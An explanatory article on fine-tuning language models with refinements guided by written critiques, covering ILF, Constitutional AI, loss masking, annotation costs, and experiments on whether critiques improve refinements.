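# Training language models on outputs refined with written feedback

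## What it means to train on refined outputs

Training on refined outputs is a way of fine-tuning a language model with written criticism. The model answers a prompt, a person or another model writes a critique of the answer, and a model then revises the answer to try to fix the faults the critic found. The original model is then fine-tuned on the revised answer. In the best-known versions of the method, the critique guides the revision but is not used as training data.

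The procedure first appeared in April 2022, in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022). The group, based at New York University, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on summaries that a model had improved using 100 human-written critiques. That December, the AI company Anthropic published a version without human critics in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), where a model criticised its own answers against a short list of written principles. In March 2023, two papers from overlapping teams named the human-feedback version Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, and *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applied it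 to short Python programs.

### Next-token prediction and the loss mask

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in a textbook on how developers train models after the initial stage. For a text of three tokens that means:

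$$p_\theta(x_1, x_2, x_3) = p_\theta(x_1) \cdot p_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdot p_\theta(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, to give higher probability to the tokens that come next in the training text. It does this by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61.

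Pretraining applies this loss to a huge body of text, mostly from the web. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with a response worth imitating. It usually also adds a loss mask, which selects the tokens that count in the loss and leaves the others as context only. In the following example, the prompt is "2 + 2 =", the response is "4" followed by a marker that ends the text, and the probabilities are made up.

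| Token | Part | Probability | Loss | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | prompt | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0 |
| + | prompt | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 |
| 2 | prompt | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0 |
| = | prompt | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 4 | response | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1 |
| end of text | response | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 |

Without a mask the losses add up to 10.52, and 9.21 of that comes from the prompt, so most of the loss would concern what users type. With the mask, 1.31 remains. If a training step raises the probability of "4" from 0.30 to 0.60, the masked loss falls to 0.62. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives the general formula, in which the mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens the model should learn to produce (the training target) and 0 for the rest:

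$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A masked token still affects the model's later predictions. When "2 + 2 =" is masked, the model still uses it to predict "4". Masking text is therefore different from deleting it, and the difference becomes important when the text is a critique.

The mask can also give tokens partial weight. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) gave prompt tokens and response tokens separate weights between 0 and 1. They trained 525 models, covering 35 weightings for each of 15 combinations of base model and dataset. The usual mask was never the best weighting, and the best one beat it by an average of 6.55% in relative terms. That figure probably overstates the gain in practice, because the best of the 35 weightings was chosen on the same benchmarks used to score it. In their 2023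 summarisation experiments, Scheurer and colleagues also tuned the prompt's weight between 0 and 1, using development data.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and critiques

The obvious source of responses worth imitating is a person who writes them. These demonstrations can be used directly for supervised fine-tuning, but writing them requires someone who can do the task well and has the time to do it in full.

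A comparison requires less of a rater, who only has to pick the better of two outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to many such choices, so that the outputs people preferred get higher scores. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Each choice carries at most one bit of information and leaves out the rater's reason. The standard reward-model loss that Lambert derives depends only on the difference between the two outputs' scores.

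A critique is a written comment on one output. It can point to the error, name the requirement that the output broke, or propose a fix. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes critiques as more informative than a score and less work to produce than a full demonstration. Chen and colleagues similarly assume that a critic of code only has to describe the bug, while a programmer who repairs it may also have to restructure the program, consult documentation and run tests. This is plausible for programs but less obviously true for summaries of at most 48 tokens, the limit in the 2023 summarisation work, because writing a new summary may take no longer than explaining what is wrong with the old one.

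Critiques are harder to train on than demonstrations or comparisons, because a critique is neither an answer the model can imitate nor a number that training can increase. Researchers have to choose among several ways of turning it into a training signal.

### One program, four pieces of data

Chen and colleagues used Mostly Basic Python Problems, a collection of 974 programming tasks for beginners. Each task comes with unit tests, which run a program on known inputs and check the results.

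The prompt asks for a function that adds up the three lowest positive numbers in a list, and it includes a sample case: for the list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7 the answer is 37. The draft, meaning the first output and the one the critic will read, is this:

```python
def sum_three_smallest_nums(lst):
    lst.sort()
    return sum(lst[:3])
```

This code gets the sample case right, since 7 + 10 + 20 is 37 and the list has no negative numbers in it. On the list −5, 1, 2, 3 it returns −2, and the correct answer is 6. The critique explains the fault: the function adds the three smallest numbers when it should add the three smallest *positive* numbers, so it has to leave out negatives and zero. The refinement, a new output that acts on the critique, keeps the draft and puts one line before the sort:

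```python
lst = [x for x in lst if x > 0]
```

The critique points out the word in the prompt that the draft missed, and the refinement uses that feedback to produce a correct program that stays close to the draft. A comparison between the draft and the refined program would show only that the refined one is better. A demonstration would provide a correct program, but it might be built quite differently from the draft.

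### Four ways to train on the same data

The same prompt, draft, critique and refinement can go into training in at least four arrangements.

| Format | What the model reads | What it learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement only | prompt | refinement |
| Critique and refinement | prompt, draft | critique, then refinement |
| Critique only | prompt, draft | critique |
| Critique shown to a teacher | prompt (the teacher also reads the draft and critique) | what the teacher produces |

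ILF and the supervised stage of Constitutional AI use the **refinement-only** format. The model reads the request for a sum of positive numbers and learns to write the function with the filter line in it. The training example omits the draft and the critique because a user will type only a prompt. A model trained to produce the repaired function only after reading a critique would learn to edit a draft, not to write the function from the prompt alone.

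A model that edits programs is also useful, because it can supply the refinements. Chen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two separate copies of CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, an openly available code model. One copy, the refinement model, learned to write a repaired program from the task, the faulty program and the critique. The other learned to write the refinement model's repaired programs from the task description alone.

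**Critique and refinement.** Here the model reads the prompt and the draft, and the loss counts everything after that:

$$L = -\log p_\theta(\text{critique} \mid \text{prompt, draft}) - \log p_\theta(\text{refinement} \mid \text{prompt, draft, critique})$$

The model learns to detect that the draft does not handle "positive" and then to repair it. However, long critiques can dominate the loss, as the prompt did in the arithmetic example, unless the developer reweights the tokens. The human critiques in the code study were far longer than the three-line body of the repaired function, averaging about 69 words.

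An ordinary chat log can hold the same four pieces, with the critique as the user's second message. Lambert describes two common conventions for masking conversations. One trains the model on only the assistant's final message, and the other trains it on all of the assistant's messages, including, in this case, the faulty draft.

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) gives the model a question and an answer that may be wrong, and trains it to write only a critique of that answer. A model trained this way on the example would practise explaining why the function fails, but never writing one that works. It would become a better programmer only if the skill of judging code carried over to writing it.

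**Critique shown to a teacher.** The last format uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the prompt, the draft and the critique, so it gives a high probability to starting the function with a filter. The student receives only the prompt and is more likely to sort the list immediately. Training moves the student's behaviour towards the teacher's, so the model should no longer need the critique to start with the filter.

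There are several ways to do the copying. Song and colleagues sample a second attempt from the model with the critique in view, then raise the probability of that attempt given the prompt alone if its reward is above the average for first attempts, and lower it if its reward is below. Lambert describes a token-by-token version in which the student writes an output, the same model scores every token again with a hint in the context, and training reduces the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the two sets of predictions. The company Cursor used a method of this type, alongside other losses, to train its coding model Composer 2.5.

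This format is closely related to plain fine-tuning on refinements. Song and colleagues show that their objective becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning if it scores second attempts only as right or wrong and doesn't compare them with first attempts. The model then learns only from correct refinements.

### Whether the critique helps, and whether its words do

The question of whether written feedback works can mean either whether the critique improves the refinement or whether training on the critique's text improves the model. These two questions require different experiments.

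In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether critiques improve refinement by having one model refine the same draft summaries with and without a critique. They measured the win rate, the share of comparisons in which human judges preferred the refinement to the draft. It was 59.4% without a critique and 63.9% with a human critique. Each number has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap is only about one and a half times its own standard error if the two estimates are independent. This suggests that the critique helps, but about two thirds of the improvement over the drafts came from simply telling the model to try again.

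Chen and colleagues ran a different control on code, shuffling the critiques so that each faulty program came with a comment about some other program. The chance that at least one of ten attempted repairs would pass all the tests dropped from 13.8% to 4.0%, so the model was clearly using the content of the critiques. The result does not show how the model would have done without a critique, and an irrelevant one may well be worse than none. Bai and colleagues did make that comparison for Constitutional AI, and found that critiques improved the revisions of small models but made little difference for large ones.

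None of these experiments tests the critique as a training target, because they all exclude the critique's tokens from the final model's loss. Testing this would require training on the same data with and without those tokens in the loss.

A refinement can be good even when the critique behind it is wrong. When Chen and colleagues had one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models write both critiques and repairs, the critiques were often irrelevant or wrong, but many of the repairs were still correct. Bai and colleagues found that their 52-billion-parameter model often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts. A bad critique does little damage if the model is trained only on the refinement and the refinement is good, but if the critique is itself a training target, the model learns to repeat the mistake.

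Conversely, a strong model might fix the sum function without help, so that the critique adds nothing to the refinement. The critique would still state that the code didn't account for the word "positive", which the extra line of code only implies. A model that learned to produce such statements might miss fewer details in the next prompt. Critique fine-tuning tests that possibility directly. Song and colleagues also test it by adding a loss during reinforcement learning that trains the model to predict the critique of its own output.

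## Collecting the written feedback

For the two ILF projects, Scheurer and colleagues collected critiques of model-written summaries of 5,000 Reddit posts, and Chen and colleagues collected 195 triples, each with a faulty program, a critique and a human repair. Both datasets are open and date from 2023. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, released a much larger open collection from the chipmaker NVIDIA, with human critiques of 81,642 chatbot responses and human edits of 14,461. The three teams gave their annotators different instructions, and some of the differences affect what a model can later learn.

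### Which drafts to criticise

In the summarisation project, an InstructGPT model wrote three summaries of each post. An annotator picked the better of two and then wrote feedback on the third, however good it was. If that summary had no faults, the annotator could write a positive comment, which gives a refinement model nothing to correct.

Chen and colleagues used unit tests to select drafts for feedback. Their model, CodeGen-Mono, wrote 30 programs for each of the 974 tasks, and on 321 tasks all 30 failed. For each of those tasks, the annotators saw up to ten failed programs and chose one that looked easy to correct, or skipped the task if none did. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA sent a response to their editors only if most annotators had rated it above "not helpful" and below "perfectly helpful", because a perfect response leaves nothing to improve and an unhelpful one needs a complete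 rewrite.

The code and NVIDIA rules favour drafts that are wrong but close to right, where a critique can save the most work. A very poor draft needs a new answer, and a critic who describes that answer in full has more or less written a demonstration. However, datasets built this way contain few of the model's worst failures.

### What to ask the critic for

Scheurer and colleagues told annotators to name only the most important shortcoming, as briefly as possible. This restriction seems to have lost little, since annotators reported no other important shortcoming for 92% of the training summaries. About 77% of the critiques concerned coverage, meaning that the summary left out something important, while 16% concerned accuracy and 5% coherence. The drafts averaged 29 tokens and the annotators' own summaries 41, under a limit of 48, so there was usually room to add the missing fact. A model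 trained on the resulting refinements therefore sees many examples of adding missing information but rather few of correcting factual errors.

Programs often had several bugs. In a sample of 50 human critiques, Chen and colleagues counted an average of 1.8 bugs per critique. The more bugs a critique addressed, the less often the refinement model's repair passed the tests. Chen and colleagues suggest giving the model the critique one step at a time. That might help, but the trend doesn't show that longer critiques caused the failures, because programs with more bugs are harder to repair however the critique is written.

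The code annotators had to describe what was wrong and how to fix it, in about one to four sentences. They could name a variable or a function but could not write a whole line of code. The instructions give an example of a bad critique, which says only that the program should use Python's `nlargest` function. The good version first explains that the program returns the smallest items when the task asks for the largest. The ban on whole lines matters for later experiments because, if annotators could write the corrected code into the critique, a test of whether critiques help would partly measure whether the model can copy.

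The summarisation group changed its instructions for writing critiques between its 2022 and 2023 papers. In 2022 the researchers wrote the critiques themselves and were told to mention how to improve the summary, while in 2023 annotators could describe the shortcoming in any way they liked. With the 2022 critiques, refinements had a win rate of 60.5% against the drafts, compared with 50.3% for refinements made without a critique. This gap was 10 points in 2022 and 4.5 points in 2023, but the standard errors are large enough that the two gaps may not really differ. If they do, the reason could be that suggested fixes are more useful to a model than descriptions of faults, though the critics, prompts and test posts also changed.

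### Who writes, and who checks

Scheurer and colleagues hired annotators through the data-labelling company Surge AI, selecting 31 after a trial. To check the annotators' work, the researchers had 17 annotators label the same ten posts. On the comparison task, the annotators agreed with the researchers 81% of the time and with each other 70% of the time. The researchers checked the critiques only by reading them, because there is no obvious way to compute agreement between two free-text comments.

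Chen and colleagues had the same person write the critique and the repair, then applied three filters. The repair had to pass every unit test, the researchers had to judge the critique correct, and the edit distance (the number of single-character changes) between the faulty program and the repair had to be less than half the length of the longer one. The last filter removes repairs that are effectively new programs. After the filters and the skipped tasks, 195 triples remained.

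Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries and forbade them to use language models. Three to five annotators each wrote a critique of 2 to 10 sentences for every response. The researchers kept the three critiques whose overall ratings agreed most, because outliers tended to be mistaken. A separate group of people then edited the response. Early on, many of these editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they personally disliked. Their edits shortened the response by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the critiques lengthened it by 33. The researchers had the tasks redone and kept 3,274 responses that had both a good and a bad edit, which they used to teach a model the difference.

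### What a critique costs

Scheurer and colleagues timed their annotators on a separate set of 200 posts and excluded anything that took under 20 seconds or over seven minutes. The times below are means, and the lengths come from the training posts.

| Task | Mean time | Standard error | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two summaries | 61.5 s | 5.3 s | none |
| Writing a critique | 182.5 s | 6.3 s | 20.4 tokens |
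| Writing an ideal summary | 195.5 s | 6.1 s | 41.0 tokens |

Writing a critique took three times as long as making a comparison and only 13 seconds less than writing a complete summary. This 7% difference is about one and a half times its standard error, treating the two means as independent. Critiques were half the length of summaries, so most of the time presumably went into finding the fault rather than typing.

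The true time saving may be somewhat larger. Annotators wrote the ideal summary last, after they had read the post, compared two summaries and worked out what a third one lacked, and they could reuse phrases from all three. Someone writing a summary without this preparation would probably need longer. The seven-minute cut-off may also have removed more slow summaries than slow critiques. Still, these figures give little support to the idea that writing a critique is much faster than writing a demonstration, at least when the demonstration is two sentences long. The whole project, including the human evaluations of the trained models, cost about $40,000, or at most $8 per training post.

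The code study can't show whether programs are a better case for critiques, as they ought to be, because it reports pay and time for the critique and the repair together. Its annotators earned $23 and took 27 minutes per sample on average, with a tenth of the samples taking 4 minutes or less and a tenth taking 43 or more. Chen and colleagues count 122 critiques behind their final model, of which 44 trained the refinement model and 78 led to a correct repair. But they needed critiques for 128 tasks to get those 78 repairs, so 172 is a fairer count.

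Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They timed 32 people with bachelor's degrees on multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. Some answered a question from scratch. Others read two people's worked answers, wrote an assessment of them and then gave their own answer.

| Test | Time to answer | Time to critique | Correct when answering | Correct when critiquing |
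|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 18.4 min | 17.0 min | 49.1% | 58.1% |
| Mathematics | 14.6 min | 14.6 min | 66.3% | 82.5% |
| Chinese reading | 17.8 min | 13.9 min | 71.6% | 78.7% |
| Figure puzzles | 16.7 min | 16.0 min | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Civil service exam | 16.3 min | 15.5 min | 69.7% | 84.4% |

The critics saved a lot of time only in Chinese reading. They were more accurate on every test, but each critic could draw on two other people's work. A majority vote among five independent answers came within about 3 points of the critics each time, so a good part of the accuracy gain may come from combining several people's work.

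Wen and colleagues also tried harder questions, with answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models in place of human ones. In mathematics, people working alone got 44% right. After reading two answers from the larger model, they got 69% right, while the model itself scored 63%. With so few questions, their lead over the model could be chance, but the improvement over their unaided answers is large. Criticising took slightly longer than answering (25.4 minutes against 23.2), so the case for critiques in this experiment is more about skill than time. People who could not have written a good demonstration could still make use of a model's attempt.

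### InstructGPT as the critic

Chen and colleagues repeated their code experiment without human critics. A later InstructGPT model, text-davinci-002, wrote both the critiques and the repairs, with one or two worked examples in its prompt. They then fine-tuned CodeGen-Mono on the repairs that passed the tests. The fine-tuned models had a pass@1 (the estimated chance that a single sampled program passes all the unit tests) of 19% with one example and 25% with two. The version with human critiques reached 36%. CodeGen-Mono scored 26% without fine-tuning, so the InstructGPT data did not help.

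The swap changed both the critic and the model that wrote the refinements, so the gap of 11 to 17 points doesn't isolate the value of a human critic. In the human version, a copy of CodeGen-Mono trained on 44 human repairs wrote the refinements. In the other version, InstructGPT wrote them, and its programs may have been harder for CodeGen-Mono to learn from, whatever critique came before them. Separating the two effects would require giving InstructGPT's critiques to the CodeGen-Mono refinement model, or the human critiques to InstructGPT.

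InstructGPT's critiques were clearly worse than the human ones. Chen and colleagues read 50 critiques from each source. Every program had failed its tests, yet 14% of InstructGPT's critiques found nothing to fix. Another 8% were unrelated to the program, and some only restated the task. None of the human critiques had the first two problems. InstructGPT's critiques addressed 1.1 bugs on average, against 1.8 for the human ones, and were about a third as long. In one task, the program had to append a count to each tuple, turning (6, 5, 8) into (6, 5, 8, 3), but it produced a nested pair, ((6, 5, 8), 3). The human critic explained that the code had to unpack the tuple first, while InstructGPT wrote that the function worked as intended.

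The team had InstructGPT critique and repair programs for 50, 100 and then 200 tasks. Pass rates rose modestly but stayed below those of the model trained with human critiques. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to feedback quality, since adding more critiques doesn't help if they miss the bug. That explanation is incomplete because the unit tests had already filtered out every failed repair, so both models trained only on correct programs. Bad critiques could do harm only by changing which tasks ended up in the training data or how the repaired programs were written. The choice of refinement model could affect the results in the same two ways, so the larger runs still don't separate its effect from that of the feedback. The runs stopped at 200 tasks because the dataset had few others.

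### Newer evidence on model critics

InstructGPT's trouble with beginners' exercises is weak evidence of what a model from 2026 would find. Even in 2022, a model trained to write critiques could help people find flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models on human critiques of summaries and released a dataset with tens of thousands of human-written critiques, refinements and ratings of critiques. People who could see the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, and most of the flaws they reported came directly from the model. People can therefore edit a model's critiques, which may be cheaper than writing their own.

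Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA compared two model critics, one fine-tuned on their human critiques and one that was only prompted. One 70-billion-parameter model edited its own responses using each critic's comments. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the edited responses scored 85.4 with the trained critic and 84.6 with the prompted one. The unedited responses scored 85.0, and both differences are within the error bars. The trained critic did better on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, and worse on MT Bench. The clearest difference was in length. The prompted critic wrote four to five times as much, and its comments often suggested adding detail. Responses edited with those comments averaged 3,587 characters, against 2,321 with the trained critic. Training on human critiques made the critic terser but did not reliably improve the edited responses. No person wrote critiques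 during this test, so it compares models with people only indirectly.

More recent work tries to stretch a small supply of human critiques further. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, train reward models that write a critique of two responses before choosing between them. They call good human critiques costly and scarce, and use 12,000 examples from HelpSteer3 alongside 48,000 that record only which response people preferred. Rewarding the model only for the right choice is risky, because with two options a worthless critique can precede a correct choice by luck. So they first train a helper model, using the human critiques, to list the points that a sound critique of a given pair should cover. A second helper marks each point as correctly covered ($m$ points), missing ($u$) or misstated ($e$), and the critique's score is:

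$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that gets two of three points right scores 0.80 if it omits the third and 0.67 if it gets the third wrong. The helper model that writes the lists then learns to cover the examples that have no human critique. On seven benchmarks, reward models trained this way beat the alternatives that Li and colleagues tested, including methods that reduce each human critique to a single similarity score. Li and colleagues did not use the critiques to refine anything, but their scoring rule would also catch a wrong critique followed by a correct repair, which the unit tests in ILF miss.

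## Turning a critique into a refinement and choosing the best one

The refinement model reads the prompt, the draft and the critique, then writes a new output. Developers usually sample several refinements, score each one and keep the best as a training example. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues asked an InstructGPT model, text-davinci-001, for "an excellent summary that incorporates the feedback on the given summary" and improves on it. The prompt then gave the Reddit post, the draft and the critique. The model wrote five refinements of each draft and then scored them.

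For code, Chen and colleagues also put the task, the faulty program and the critique into one prompt, then sampled 30 repairs for each task. They ran the unit tests on all 30 and picked one at random from those that passed, if any.

Asking the model for a better summary lets it change things the critic never mentioned. Li and colleagues, who mainly use critiques to train reward models, also have a much stricter prompt for editing chatbot responses. It forbids any change the critique doesn't call for, even correcting other errors. The looser prompt makes sense for producing training data, where any improvement is welcome, but the strict one is better for finding out what the critique itself contributed.

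### Whether the model acts on the critique

In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues checked whether models could follow a critique at all, using an artificial task that they repeated in 2023. They generated sentences containing up to ten insults and told the model to remove one, two or three of them and change nothing else. One sentence was "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot", and the model had to remove the word "jerk". An answer counted only if it matched the target sentence exactly. These are the 2023 results:

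| Parameters (partly estimated) | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 billion | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1 billion | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.8% |

Scheurer and colleagues concluded that only the largest models could use feedback, and they ran their summarisation experiments only on those. The test was stricter than it looks, because the target in the example above also drops the comma after "nice person", so a model that removed only the insult would have failed.

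Model size is a much poorer guide today to how well a model refines its output. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models tasks such as writing a text with an exact number of words or with certain words in certain positions. After each attempt, a checking program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, while the much larger Qwen3 32B reached 56.0%.

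When Llama 3.1 8B revised drafts by Qwen3 14B to hit an exact length, it succeeded 84.6% of the time, while Qwen3 14B succeeded on only 15.8% of the same drafts. Both models received exact feedback, so the difference must lie in how they revise, and worse starting drafts do not explain the gaps between models. Anyone using ILF today would have to test the refinement model, because neither a good critique nor a large model guarantees a good refinement.

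Even a successful repair doesn't prove that the model used the critique, since it might have found the fault alone. To test this, Chen and colleagues shuffled the critiques so that the model received a critique of some other program. CodeGen-Mono's pass@10 dropped from 13.8% to 4.0%, and its pass@1 from 2.0% to 0.4%. Part of the remaining 4.0% is probably luck. The model had already failed 30 times on every task, but if it solves a task on 2% of its attempts, it still has a 55% chance of failing 30 times in a row.

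*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a fuller design for writing tasks, in which one Qwen3-8B model revises the same drafts under four conditions:

| What the model sees | What the condition measures |
|---|---|
| No critique | the effect of a second attempt |
| A generic critique | the effect of a general request for improvement |
| A critique of another draft | the effect of the critic's style, without relevant content |
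| The critique of this draft | all of the above, plus relevant content |

The difference between the last two rows isolates the value of a critique being about the draft in question.

### Training a refinement model

CodeGen-Mono used the critiques, but only 2% of its repairs worked. Chen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their separate refinement model on 44 human repairs. On 128 other tasks, the fine-tuned model reached a pass@1 of 19% and a pass@10 of 47%. For 61% of those tasks, at least one of its 30 repairs passed the tests.

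This is a large gain from 44 examples, but it's unclear what the model learned. It may have become better at reading critiques, or it may have just learned to make small edits. The annotators made as few changes as possible, so imitating their style could help even without a useful critique. Chen and colleagues report the shuffled control only for the model before fine-tuning. Running it again afterwards would have shown how much of the gain depended on the critiques.

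A refinement model can also be useful even if it fails most of the time. At a pass@1 of 19%, about four out of five repairs were wrong, but the unit tests filtered them out with almost no effort. Summaries have no equivalent test, so it matters more that each refinement is good.

### How much the critique adds to a second attempt

Scheurer and colleagues measured the new summaries' win rates over the drafts. They also had people check whether each new summary addressed the main point of the critique, even if it was written without access to the critique.

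| Summary | Win rate over the draft | Main point fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement without a critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Refinement with a critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Refinement with a critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Written by a person | 83.2% | 74.0% |

A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement, so the full procedure gained 19.1 points. Asking the model to try again accounts for 9.4 of those points (49%), the critique for 4.5 (24%) and selection for 5.2 (27%). The split is approximate because the researchers did not try best-of-five on refinements written without a critique. If selection had added the same 5.2 points to those refinements, their win rate would have been 64.6%, slightly higher than with a critique but no selection.

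The figures for the main point are better evidence that the critique works. It raised the share of refinements that fixed the main point by 18.8 percentage points, about six times the standard error of the difference. Critiques clearly directed the model towards the fault, but judges comparing whole summaries rated the refinements only slightly better, possibly because adding a missing fact can push out another under the 48-token limit.

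The human summaries addressed the critique's main point only 74.0% of the time, although the same annotator wrote both the critique and the summary. Either annotators left out their own point in about a quarter of cases, or the judges disagreed with them about what counted as addressing it. A refinement model is therefore unlikely to reach 100% on this measure, which makes 57.4% look better.

How much of the improvement comes from trying again varies a lot between experiments. In 2022, refinements written without a critique were no better than the drafts, and only 15% of them addressed any point in the critique. The figure was 72% for refinements that were written with the critique and chosen as the best of 20. In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) had a GPT-3 model alphabetize lists of words. It got 63.7% of the lists right at first, 65.9% after the request "Improve the answer."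 and 75.9% after a correct critique, so trying again accounted for less than a fifth of the improvement. These critiques named a definite error, such as a missing word, which leaves little room for interpretation.

More recent models can find many faults without help. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers by OpenAI's o3 model. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive users, so it would have deleted every user. Two models then revised the answers with different amounts of feedback, and a stronger model judged whether the planted error was gone.

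| What the model sees | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Full feedback added 9 points for Gemini and 32 for the much smaller Qwen model. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that critiques did little to improve large models' revisions. It also suggests that instructions to annotators matter most when the refinement model is weak, since Qwen gained another 15 points when the feedback explained how to fix the fault as well as identifying it.

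Planted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own, because the reviser did not make them. On real conversations in which a user had complained, Gemini resolved the complaint 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it. The figures for Qwen were 53% and 26%. These results are less reliable, since the judging model's verdicts often differed from those of human annotators on this data, but they suggest that feedback also helps with errors that were not planted.

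In other studies, trying again without feedback helps very little. *RefineBench* (2025) tests 34 models in 11 fields by asking them to improve an answer, either without guidance or with a list of the requirements it still misses. According to *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), unguided revision hardly helped in those tests, while targeted feedback brought frontier models close to a perfect score. In *Seq@K*'s own tests on 28 difficult reasoning tasks, five independent attempts solved at most about 14%, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% in five attempts with feedback after each failure. Across the paper's benchmarks, critics tended to help far more when they could see the grading criteria, so some of the benefit of feedback comes from information the model never had.

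These experiments suggest that a critique helps most when the model cannot find the fault by itself. Rereading the text often reveals an omission in a short summary or a planted error, but it does not reveal a requirement that the model misinterpreted or had no information about.

Experts' votes take less time to collect than written comments and might supply some of the same information. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) sets out a comparison between revisions based on experts' written comments and revisions where the model is shown only which response the experts voted for. In the second case, the model has to infer the experts' reasons from general knowledge, which may be wrong in a specialised field.

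### Correct critiques that the model does not follow

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to give models nearly ideal critiques. GPT-4.1 mini, given the correct answer and a full solution where one existed, explained each mistake without revealing the answer. The models could make up to ten attempts per problem. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024 (competition mathematics problems), even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below the level they would have reached by acting on all the valid feedback. On GPQA (difficult science questions), the shortfall was 3 to 8 points.

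The team then classified the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 still got wrong. Depending on the benchmark, the models failed to act on clear and accurate feedback in 62.8% to 100% of these cases, which the team calls feedback resistance. Bad critiques explained most of the rest. "Feedback resistance" may be too strong a term for hard mathematics, because a model can accept that a step is wrong and still be unable to work out the right one.

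Resistance had no clear link to the model's confidence, the familiarity of the subject, or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions. For ILF, this suggests that a second refinement model could repair some drafts that the first cannot.

Current models follow simple instructions much better, as the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show, but the problem remains. Yen and colleagues found that some models resubmitted their answer unchanged, while others addressed all the feedback but broke a requirement that their previous answer had met. The second kind of refinement would pass a check that only tested whether the model had followed the critique.

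Having the draft in the prompt may cause some of the repetition. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines six small models that use software tools by writing commands. A failed command was never the models' most likely output before it appeared in their context. Once the command and its error message were in context, the models repeated the command token for token in 19% of cases. Most of the effect came from having the command available to copy, and the content of the error message made little difference.

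A refinement prompt always contains the draft, so the model may copy it, and some of the refinements in the 2023 summarisation work were exact copies. Sampling several refinements helps only if they differ. In the *Feedback Friction* experiments, more random sampling alone helped little. Drawing 25 answers and discarding any that the model had already tried worked better, though accuracy still fell short of the target.

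### Choosing among the refinements

Unit tests are an unusually good way to choose a refinement because they directly check for what the developer wants. They don't check whether the program followed the critique, but a correct program is enough when the model is trained only on the refinement.

For summaries, Scheurer and colleagues asked text-davinci-001 whether the new summary incorporated the feedback and used the probabilities of the two possible answers as a score:

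$$R = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the refinement scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The score depends on how the question is worded, so the researchers averaged the scores from five wordings. They then had people compare each selector's choice with one picked at random from the same five refinements.

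| Selector | Win rate over a random choice | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 48.3% | 3.0 |
| Asking whether the summary followed the critique | 56.0% | 3.0 |
| GPT-3 reward model | 61.8% | 2.9 |
| OPT reward model | 63.3% | 2.7 |
| Longest refinement | 65.0% | 2.7 |

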